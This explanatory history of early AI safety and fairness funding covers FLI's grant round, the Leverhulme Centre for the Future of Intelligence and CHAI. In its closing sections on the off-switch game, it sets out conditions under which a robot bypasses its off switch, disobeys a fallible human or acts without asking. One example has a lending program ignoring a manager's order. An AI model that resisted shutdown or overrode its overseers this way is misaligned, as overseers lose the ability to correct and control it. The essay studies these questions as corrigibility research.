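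Vincent Conitzer's $200,000 project came a little closer to the fairness scholars' concerns. His team at Duke University planned to build a program that makes moral judgments, partly by learning which factors affect people's judgments. People could then compare their judgments with the program's and notice mistakes "such as partiality", which means unduly favouring some people over others, as a biased loan officer does. But the team wanted to use a machine to correct people, while the fairness scholars worried about machines that had learned people's prejudices.

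Several other projects shared a theme with FAT/ML but applied it to different problems. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for work on mobile robots and small drones that could explain their decisions. Explanation had been one of the main subjects in Montreal. The team planned to search the records of a robot's sensors and actions for the reasons behind its behaviour, so that someone could ask the robot about its choices and correct it. Papers from the project describe robots that narrate their journeys. Some of the methods might carry over to a lender's model, but a rejected borrower also needs to know whether the reason was lawful. The borrower is also questioning a system that works for the lender, while the person questioning Veloso's robot is usually the one it works for.

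Dietterich's project had "transparent" in its title and also received $200,000. Most of the plan dealt with "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never thought of. The program would learn to detect when a case was unlike anything in its training data, then act cautiously and request help from a person. Members of a minority whose records the program flagged as unusual could benefit from having a person review their cases, but they could also face extra checks that other people avoid. The abstract does not discuss either possibility.

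Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, received $116,974 to study legal responsibility for autonomous systems. If a shopping program or a driverless car does something its maker could not have predicted, it is hard to say who should pay, because the law usually ties blame to what someone intended or could have foreseen. This is a question about accountability, which is also part of FAT/ML's name. Tschantz and Datta had encountered the same difficulty with Google's job advertisements. Asaro's summary, however, is about harm to people and property rather than unequal treatment.

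Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, received $200,000 to design rules under which many AI systems with different owners would behave well towards one another. The plan included algorithms that protect privacy, and FLI's list of publications from the round includes two papers on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a program's output reveals very little about any one person in its data. Protecting privacy does not prevent discrimination, although the two issues are often discussed together, as they were in the White House review of big data. A lender could keep everyone's records secret and still treat one group worse.

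Michael Webb of Stanford University received $76,318 to work out the best taxes and subsidies for an economy becoming fully automated. More automation may leave more people needing support, but the taxes that pay for that support discourage the work that technological progress depends on. Webb was interested in fairness as a matter of who gets how much, and he divided people by skill and employment. None of the winners proposed to study the gaps by race and gender that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had mentioned.

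Of the technical projects, Percy Liang's at Stanford, which received $255,160, arguably had the most to offer fairness research. Machine learning normally produces the model with the fewest errors on average. Liang's team proposed to use minimax optimisation, which looks for the model with the best worst-case result over a range of possible conditions. The made-up lender's model wrongly refuses 3% of reliable applicants in group A and 23% in group B, or 5% overall. If a second model wrongly refused 6% in each group, the usual method would still choose the first, because 5% is lower than 6%. A minimax method that compared the two groups would choose the second, because its worst result is 6% instead of 23%. Liang's abstract gives failing sensors and changing user preferences as examples of different conditions, but does not mention groups of people.

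Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne listed credit risk among the uses of machine learning relevant to his project. But the project was about security, and the danger was that dishonest applicants might trick the lender's model. Adrian Weller, who later worked on fairness, received $50,000 to study AI systems that police other AI systems.

The results followed the grant plans. FLI lists 43 publications from the round's first year or so, and none has "fairness" or "discrimination" in its title. In July 2016 the White House and New York University held a meeting on AI's near-term social and economic effects, which was probably the event on FLI's list closest to the fairness scholars' concerns. Two grant winners, Asaro and Veloso, took part. This was only slight contact, and since FLI did not hold the meeting, it reflects the two researchers' interests more than FLI's.

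### Open Philanthropy's second look

In April 2017 Open Philanthropy published its review of the results so far. It repeated FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that winners had organised or attended. If the 43 papers are the ones on FLI's list, however, several are working papers or technical reports, and one dates from 2013, two years before the grants. The workshop figure also includes events where a winner only gave a talk.

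The review is more useful on what the money changed. Daniel Dewey, by then in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI work, thought four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and they probably would not have happened otherwise. Dewey and Lempel were less enthusiastic about two other sets of grants:

- Eight went to people or organisations within effective altruism, who would probably have done similar work anyway.
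- Six went to projects on policy and strategy. Some of these might also have gone ahead without FLI, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them.

The review did not name the projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. Eight grants is more than a fifth of the total, so a good part of the money stayed within the network that had produced FLI, though most of it did not. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had thought the panel treated mainstream academics and existing safety researchers even-handedly.

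By 2017, Open Philanthropy's main worry was that some academics had simply relabeled their usual research as AI safety. It was also puzzled that many projects cost so little. Many three-year grants averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student. Of the eight projects it had rescued with its own money, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the round had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth the time.

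These judgments were not independent. Dewey had helped FLI run the round and co-written the research priorities, Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and FLI's staff read the review before it came out. These ties make the criticisms more believable than the praise. The reviewers judged the round by what it had done for AI safety and did not consider whether it had reached researchers in neighbouring fields.

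FLI had planned to concentrate later grant rounds on whatever proved most successful. For the next round, its *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) took many suggestions from two technical agendas: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, and MIRI's *Agent Foundations*.

### Who might have applied

FLI could fairly reply that it held an open competition and could fund only the proposals it received. There were few fairness scholars in early 2015, and they had little time to apply. Hardt and Hanna Wallach could not have applied through their employers, because companies were not eligible.

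A rough calculation supports this reply. If every application had the same 37-in-300 chance of success, the probability that all the fairness proposals failed would be about 67% for three proposals, 27% for ten and 7% for twenty. The lack of a winner would be surprising only if many fairness scholars had applied. The field's first one-day workshop had only just taken place, so they probably did not submit twenty applications.

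But FLI influenced who applied. It wrote the conditions in the call, which favoured work on far more capable AI and research that ordinary funders would neglect, and it chose the examples. It took advice on its priorities from experts on robots, weapons, employment and machine learning, but apparently from nobody who specialised in discrimination. A fairness scholar who read the call could reasonably have decided that it was meant for other people. The most likely explanation is that few or no fairness scholars applied, partly because their field was so small and partly because of how FLI had described what it wanted.

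The public record cannot confirm this. It shows what FLI asked for and what it funded, and that none of the fifteen people from O'Neil's account led a winning project. It does not list the full teams, so one of the fifteen could have been a junior partner. The rejected applications are confidential, so the record also does not show whether the panel turned down a proposal on discrimination. FLI gave Open Philanthropy the details of all the proposals and the panel's written reports, so both organisations have had the information to settle the question. Publishing a count of the 300 applications by topic, without names, would be enough.

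## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, December 2015 to October 2016

The largest grant in FLI's first round was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Five months later Cambridge announced a second AI centre, CFI, funded by £10 million (then about $15 million) from the Leverhulme Trust. That was more than twice what FLI had awarded to all 37 of its winners combined.

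Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave money because they were worried about AI, whereas CFI's funder, the Leverhulme Trust, is a British charity that pays for research in almost any subject. *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) publicised the competition that CFI won, alongside articles on French gem collectors and on whether the Normans built their castle mounds.

### The Leverhulme Trust's competition

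The Trust announced the competition on 10 December 2014, two days before the FAT/ML workshop in Montreal. Each winning centre would get up to £10 million over ten years. The Trust wanted "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" on a topic that mattered to contemporary societies, expected each centre to combine several disciplines, and was willing to take more risk than usual. Each university could make only one bid.

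Applicants were unsure what "disruptive" meant. In *Picking Winners* (2015), a university research officer describes phoning the Trust to ask. The question surprised the staff, who said the word meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. By the officer's account, the Trust also wanted a realistic centre so new that it had no equivalent in the world. Ten groups at the officer's university competed to submit its one bid. It is unclear how Cambridge chose its bid.

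The Trust chose four winners: CFI and centres for forensic science at Dundee, new materials at Liverpool and climate change at Sheffield. CFI was the only one based in the humanities, which may have helped it. Many of the bids had come mainly from the physical and life sciences, and in its call for the next round, which appears in the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, the Trust said it hoped the humanities and social sciences would play a bigger part.

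### The bid and the grant

CFI's bid came from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price, Tallinn and Rees had proposed in 2012. Price led the group that won the funding, according to *A Fair Go*, the University of Cambridge's profile of him. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, developed the proposal with the group.

A third party was Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). In *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, a post for effective altruists, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the proposal was "developed by us at CSER". The notice on CSER's own website, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), credits CSER and CRASSH equally, and Price said that such an ambitious proposal would have been impossible without CRASSH. Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably simplifying for readers who knew CSER. But CRASSH's involvement may help explain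 why a centre that grew out of research on extinction came to study democracy and science fiction.

CFI was to be separate from CSER but work closely with it. It would also work with the Oxford and Cambridge policy centre that FLI had funded and that Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led.

The grant came to £1 million a year, shared by four universities. Cambridge's announcements did not include a budget, but Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, told FLI's readers that the first priority was to hire an executive director, followed by about ten postdoctoral researchers across disciplines and universities. In the post for effective altruists, Ó hÉigeartaigh called ten a minimum, because CSER was looking for other donors to match the money.

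Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed the length of the grant. FLI's projects lasted three years at most, so a young researcher who took one up had no assurance of a job in the field afterwards. Ten years of funding would help make the field one where talented people could expect lasting careers.

### Directors, partners and first staff

Price became CFI's academic director. The deputy director was Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning researcher and Cambridge's professor of information engineering. Three partner groups at other universities, which CFI called spokes, would each receive part of the funding and run part of the research. Nick Bostrom led the spoke at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley.

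Price and all three spoke leaders had been at FLI's conference in San Juan eleven months earlier, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CFI would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda". Bostrom, one of the spoke leaders, said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the grant would let FHI "significantly further scale up our own research".

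The executive director, Stephen Cave, came from outside this group. Cave had a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge and had spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat before becoming a full-time writer. Cave's 2012 book, *Immortality*, is about the wish to live for ever. Cambridge announced the appointment on 4 July 2016, and Cave still directs the centre.

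Much of the job was to get people from different disciplines to work together. In an interview with Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, Cave said that no single discipline owned the question of AI's effects or studied it systematically. CFI wanted engineers, social scientists, philosophers and lawyers to develop a shared language, and "the first step is learning how to talk to each other". Cave also dealt with technology companies, which feared that AI would provoke a public backlash, as genetically modified food had, and that anger over lost jobs would lead governments to ban products such as driverless cars.

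At least thirteen people had leading roles in 2016, so with administrators the first team probably numbered about 15. Besides the six directors and spoke leaders and Ó hÉigeartaigh, they were:

- Anna Alexandrova, Marta Halina and Stephen John, philosophers of science at Cambridge
- David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge
- Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI
- Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge who had won one of FLI's grants.

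Six of the thirteen were philosophers and four were computer scientists.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the postdoctoral researchers to start in about April 2017, and CFI was still advertising for them that winter. Three of the advertisements, each for a three-year post in Cambridge, show which disciplines it wanted to recruit from.

| Project | Advertised | Disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Intelligence | October 2016 | Psychology, neuroscience, computer science, robotics, philosophy |
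| Agents and Persons | January 2017 | Philosophy of mind, personal identity and AI; cognitive science |
| Policy and Responsible Innovation | February 2017 | Science and technology studies, public policy, political science, computer science, economics, law |

A message headed *Cambridge Postdoc Job* (2017) publicised the policy post, which would have suited a fairness scholar best because several of its disciplines already contributed to work on discrimination and accountability. Karina Vold, a philosopher of mind, was one of the first researchers to arrive and was a research fellow from 2017 to 2020. Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science, also worked on the early projects.

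### The launch on 19 October 2016

CFI therefore opened with directors and plans but few full-time researchers. It launched on a Wednesday evening in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building. Ghahramani introduced the main speaker, Stephen Hawking, who had helped write the 2014 article calling for more research on AI's risks and said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!"

The transcript is in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Hawking began by joking that people spend a lot of time studying history, which is mostly "the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He then argued that there is no deep difference between what a brain can do and what a computer can do, so computers can in theory match and exceed human intelligence. He said they might help end disease and poverty, and even repair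 some of the damage industry has done to nature.

Hawking listed near and distant dangers together. He mentioned powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and great disruption to the economy, followed by an AI that might develop a will of its own, in conflict with people's. He did not rank these dangers or suggest that attention to one would come at the expense of another.

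Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex and one of CFI's advisers, was more concerned with AI's limitations, which she said "present grave dangers given uncritical use". She worried that people would trust a machine less capable than they thought, which is almost the reverse of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's fear of a superintelligence more capable than its makers realise. Her warning applies to a lender that relies on a credit model without checking its errors, so it was closer to the fairness scholars' concerns than anything in Hawking's speech.

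Cave combined the two worries in an interview with Agence France-Presse. *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub* (Guihaire, 2016) reports that he wanted AI systems to have "goals aligned with human values" and not to develop in unwelcome directions. He also said that people need to be very sure the systems are trustworthy before handing over important decisions to them. The first concern is a standard statement of value alignment, while the second applies equally to a program that helps a judge decide on bail.

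None of these speakers mentioned discrimination, at least in the transcript of Hawking's speech and the published quotations from the others. Hawking's line about the few and the many came closest, but it was about power in general.

### The first ten projects

At its launch, CFI planned seven projects for its first three years. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a later piece for European philosophers of science, Price counted ten. The table gives the ten most likely candidates, based mainly on CFI's *Completed Projects* archive and its job advertisements. "Probably" marks leaders inferred from their field or job title.

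| Project | Leader | Question | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Alignment | Teams at FHI and CHAI | How can designers stop AI from accidentally acting against human values? | Long-term safety |
| Horizon-Scanning and Road-Mapping | Probably Snyder-Beattie | Which breakthroughs might come, and how would they change society? | Forecasting |
| Trust and Transparency | Weller | How can people understand an AI's decisions and know when to rely on it? | Trustworthy and interpretable machine learning |
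| Policy and Responsible Innovation | Unclear | How can engineers, governments and others develop AI responsibly together? | Policy, near and long term |
| Autonomous Weapons | Unclear | How could countries regulate weapons that act on their own? | A near-term danger |
| Politics and Democracy | Probably Runciman | What will AI do to political accountability and representation? | Democracy |
| AI Narratives | Cave and others | How do stories about intelligent machines affect real technology? | Narratives |
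| Kinds of Intelligence | Halina, with Imperial | What forms can intelligence take in animals, machines and mixtures of the two? | Kinds of intelligence |
| Agents and Persons | Price | Will AI systems always be tools, or could some be persons with rights? | Philosophy of mind |
| Science, Value and the Future of Intelligence | Probably Alexandrova and John | What values do scientists build into their ideas of intelligence? | Philosophy of science |

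Long-term safety was the main subject of only one project, value alignment, which CFI left to the Oxford and Berkeley groups already working on it. The policy project also drew partly on safety concerns, and CFI's description of it cites the open letter from Puerto Rico as a sign that a "safety and benefits" culture could grow within the industry. Most of the other projects had leaders in Cambridge and could have gone ahead even if nobody expected machines to surpass people.

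Trust and Transparency was the project closest to the fairness scholars. Weller was leading it by the time of the launch. The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* divides the work into three strands:

- **Transparency.** A neural network learns from examples and does not follow rules that someone wrote down, so even its designers may be unable to say why it reached a decision. The project would look for ways to make the reasons understandable.
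- **Reliability.** An AI system may meet conditions quite unlike those it trained on. One idea was for the system to monitor its own situation and switch to a fallback mode when conditions changed too much. A delivery robot that had trained only in dry weather might, for example, stop and call for help in snow.
- **Trustworthiness.** A machine that can work out what people believe and want may be better at helping them, but it may also be better at deceiving and manipulating them.

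Transparency had been a main theme in Montreal, and the reliability strand resembles the project that Tom Dietterich ran with FLI's money. But fairness is not one of the three strands. The made-up lender's model could meet all three aims and still wrongly refuse a far larger share of reliable applicants from group B than from group A. Price later described the technical side of CFI's research as including how to make machine learning "fair, trustworthy, and interpretable". Both descriptions are undated, so fairness may have been part of the plan from the start or may have come in as the field grew. (Weller did later publish on fairness with specialists in it.)

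Some of the humanities projects approached discrimination through the definition of intelligence. Scientists who define intelligence also decide, in effect, which abilities count. Cave told Armstrong that Western philosophers had long said that the intelligent should rule, and that men had justified denying women the vote by claiming to be cleverer. If people now built machines on a narrow idea of intelligence, the old link between cleverness and power might carry over to the machines. Kinds of Intelligence was meant to widen that idea with an "atlas" of different ways of being clever, including those of crows and octopuses. This work has little in common with measuring error rates, but both deal with how a supposedly neutral measure can favour some people over others.

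### Why CFI took up both sets of questions

CFI may have been broad because philosophers ran it and a general charity paid for it. The charity's role is easier to support. *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding* (Smith, 2017), an interview about the Trust's second competition, reported that centres could study any subject but must not duplicate work already happening on a similar scale. The research officer had described much the same rule in the first competition.

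That rule would have been awkward for a centre devoted only to the dangers of very advanced AI. The Oxford Martin School already called FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines, and Cambridge had CSER. A centre that covered AI's benefits as well as its risks, with FHI as a partner, was easier to present as something new. Unlike FLI, the Leverhulme Trust did not ask applicants to give priority to very advanced AI.

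The fact that philosophers led CFI explains less. Philosophers tend to ask questions that apply to both present and future machines, such as what makes a decision trustworthy, but a philosopher also ran FHI, which concentrated on the long term. Weller, who led the project closest to fairness, worked on machine learning, so CFI's mix of disciplines was probably more important than having philosophers as leaders.

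The founders' statements from December 2015 fit this explanation only in part. Ó hÉigeartaigh told effective altruists that CFI would have the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", with a "slightly broader remit" than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk. In the version for FLI's website, the remit was simply "broader". In both versions his example of a near-term problem was autonomous weapons, which FLI had already taken up, and he did not mention bias, privacy or transparency. Gordon Marshall, the Trust's director, gave a similar impression in its newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2016), where he wrote that CFI would create a field on "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence".

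Ó hÉigeartaigh's readers cared mostly about the long term, which may have influenced what he emphasised. The press release, written for a wider public, promised research on both the short and the long term, but the only near-term problems it named were weapons and drones.

The emphasis had changed by the launch. The University of Cambridge (2016) announced CFI as the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term", and its list of topics now included making algorithms transparent and AI's effects on democracy. The text of the bid would show whether the founders added these subjects during 2016 or had included them from the start but not mentioned them in December.

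The founders later defended the combination on principle. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities, one concerned with problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias and the other with superhuman machines. They thought it a mistake to treat the two as unconnected, because policies and working relationships developed for today's systems could affect how people handle far more powerful ones, and researchers on present problems could use the other group's forecasts. This is a reason for each group to read the other's work, but it does not determine how to divide a fixed budget between them.

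In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) wrote that CFI had been explicit in seeking to include both short-term and long-term risks. Price gave limited time and funds as one reason for a joined-up approach, because too much specialisation would be inefficient. A critic could reply that specialists often get more done. Price was writing with hindsight, during a public quarrel over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and mainly to defend the study of extinction. Price argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

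The 2016 announcement supports Price's memory of what CFI set out to do, but CFI had not yet brought in the specialists. None of the thirteen people who led CFI in its first year appears in O'Neil's account of the Montreal workshop. As with FLI's guest list, this proves little, because O'Neil named only fifteen people. But CFI had more time than FLI to look for fairness scholars. FLI held its conference three weeks after the workshop, while Cambridge announced CFI's first directors and spoke leaders a year after the workshop, and announced Cave seven months after that.

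## The Center for Human-Compatible AI, August 2016

Stuart Russell was already leading CFI's Berkeley group when he opened CHAI at the same university. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) dates the launch grant to 29 August, seven weeks before CFI's opening evening in Cambridge. The grant, from Open Philanthropy, was $5,555,550 over five years.

### What the launch grant was for

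Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities have used, according to Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Many AI researchers had learned the subject from the book, which probably made them take his warnings more seriously.

By 2016 Russell had spent a year working on value alignment with funding from FLI. He told FLI that the work was leading to "some surprising new ideas" about what safe AI might look like (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). He hoped to recruit doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to continue it.

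Open Philanthropy had several times discussed supporting Russell. After it made AI risk a major priority for 2016, they began to talk about a new centre in concrete terms. Russell had a few other funders, but he had already committed most of their money or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without a large new grant.

Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for an academic home for AI safety. Its staff expected a centre to help newcomers learn about the subject and perhaps build a career in it, and to give researchers who already cared about it more time to work on it. They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of AI research. Price had made much the same case for putting CSER in Cambridge. An unfinished study had given Open Philanthropy's staff the impression that successful efforts to build new fields very often included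 new academic centres.

They also thought Russell was hard to replace, because they knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, written under the grantmaker's old name, put its AI risk grants for 2016 at about $11 million. CHAI received half of that, and its grant was more than four-fifths the size of FLI's 37 awards combined.

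### The budget and the forecast

Russell estimated that with full funding CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. The grant of $1.1 million a year would cover 56% to 74% of the first year's budget but only about a sixth of the later one. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy did not wait for it.

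Open Philanthropy had started recording numerical forecasts with its grants so that it could check its judgment afterwards. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation reasonably good.

It probably succeeded, though the evidence is better for the reputation than for the spending. In Open Philanthropy's suggestions for donors in 2017, Daniel Dewey wrote that he knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received better than CHAI's *Inverse Reward Design*. NIPS had accepted it for a talk, as it does with only a small share of papers. Dewey had reason to view Open Philanthropy's grants favourably, but the conference's reviewers had no such reason. CHAI's researchers also told Dewey that many applicants to Berkeley's AI doctoral programme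 now mentioned safety as a possible subject.

CHAI was not looking for more money in December 2017, according to a guide for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. One estimate from the end of 2018, based on CHAI's finances, put its budget for the next year at around $3 million. This makes it likely, but not certain, that CHAI's spending had passed $2 million by August 2018, when the two years ended. It is unclear how Open Philanthropy scored the forecast. In a 2022 review of its forecasting, Open Philanthropy warned that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, so an official score would not fully settle whether the forecast came true.

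Open Philanthropy's later grants suggest that it was satisfied. It added $200,000 over two years for student and postdoctoral research. In 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate.

### The investigators, staff and students

Eight professors at three universities founded CHAI.

| Investigator | University | Main field |
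|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | AI |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robot learning |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Interaction between people and robots |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Automated reasoning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Game theory and markets for software agents |
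| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

Seven of the eight were professors of computer science, and Griffiths was a psychologist. The group had no lawyer, philosopher, sociologist, political scientist or economist, although Halpern and Wellman used game theory, which economists also use. At CFI, by contrast, philosophers were the largest group.

CHAI's researchers accepted that they needed the social sciences, since what counts as "beneficial" depends on people. But they turned to psychology to explain how individuals think and choose, whereas discrimination is largely a matter of law, history and institutions. Much of the FAT/ML workshop was computer science, so CHAI could also have found a fairness scholar in its own field. The missing disciplines therefore only partly explain why it began without one. None of the eight appears in O'Neil's account of the workshop.

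CHAI had few staff at first. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch it and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Rosie Campbell joined from the BBC's research department as assistant director in October 2017.

Students did much of the research. CHAI's *Spotlights* has profiles of several from about 2017:

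- Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist whose advisers were Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, studied machines that are uncertain about their objectives.
- Smitha Milli, who later published with fairness scholars, worked on when a robot should disobey.
- Daniel Filan, who was interested in effective altruism, compared designing a safe AI to writing a contract that pays someone to do a job.
- Vael Gates, a neuroscience student of Griffiths's, studied how people infer one another's beliefs and intentions.

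The plan to train researchers worked. In July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that Hadfield-Menell would become a professor at MIT and Rohin Shah would join DeepMind, while Jaime Fernández Fisac was starting as a professor at Princeton. That autumn, CHAI (2020) reported having nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, roughly 25 doctoral students and five staff members.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

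CHAI's founding idea was that a machine should try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is. Two months before the launch, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical definition of value alignment.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers assign each outcome a number called a reward, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop around 1998, the program observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward that person is pursuing.

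This method has two flaws as an approach to alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have it. Second, the method assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, whereas a good teacher slows down, explains the steps and points out where the spare coffee is.

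Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with both by making the situation a game with two players, a human and a robot. It works as follows:

1. Chance sets the starting state of the world, *s*, and a parameter, *θ*, that describes what the human values. The human knows *θ*. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is.
2. Both players see the state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*), which depends on the state, the two actions and *θ*.
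4. Each sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and they play again.

The players try to get the highest total reward. Since the robot and the human share the same reward, the robot benefits from learning *θ* and the human benefits from teaching it, so nobody has to program in either behaviour.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple 1 − *θ*, and the robot initially treats every *θ* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

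Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected the human to act this way would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, that step is worth only 1, but a robot that expects to be taught would infer that the human has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, which is 3.16 higher.

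Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the human and the robot can play optimally by basing their choices only on the current state, the robot's beliefs about *θ* and, in the human's case, *θ* itself. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which players have private information, although realistic versions are still very hard.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then asked whether a robot of this kind would let someone turn it off. A machine does not need a survival instinct to resist, because it can achieve almost any goal more easily while it is running. Russell's example is fetching coffee, which a machine can't do once it is switched off.

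*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the human will value the result. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

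| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human knows whether the action is good or bad and will stop it only if it is bad. The robot loses nothing by being stopped in that case, since its reward is the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that with a rational human, one who always makes the better choice, a robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by waiting, because the human's decision gives it no new information.

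The result can fail when the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 instead of 6, which is still better than acting. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch. The two options are equal at an error rate of 40%, which is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. In this simple version, a robot that favours acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would bypass the switch if the human made mistakes 10% of the time.

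Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed more realistically that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

*E*[*π*′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human responds sensibly, and less reason when it is confident and the human often overrules it. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot might treat an adult the same way.

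Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful. The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, showed that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect human can do better by sometimes disobeying. But if its model leaves out something the human cares about, it disobeys too often. This could matter for fairness if, for example, a manager at the made-up lender noticed group B's higher error rate and ordered the program to change its decisions. If the program's model of what the manager wants included only profit, it might treat the order as a mistake and ignore it. Milli and colleagues concluded that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience.

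Private information causes trouble even when the human never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagined an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. The value of running it depends on both:

| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
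|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

The four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks first, the user does best by agreeing only on a new computer, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues, who worked at CHAI, also found cases in which giving the human more information made the AI defer less.

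The guide for donors had already described the early papers as thoughtful but expressed doubt that they showed machines would naturally accept correction, at least reliably enough for safety. Garber's results support that doubt. The off-switch game is still a useful argument against building machines that are certain of their goals, but it does not prove that an uncertain machine will be safe.

### From one human to several

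A fairness scholar would probably object instead that the game has only one human. Discrimination involves at least two people or groups, one of whom gets worse treatment, so the game cannot represent it.

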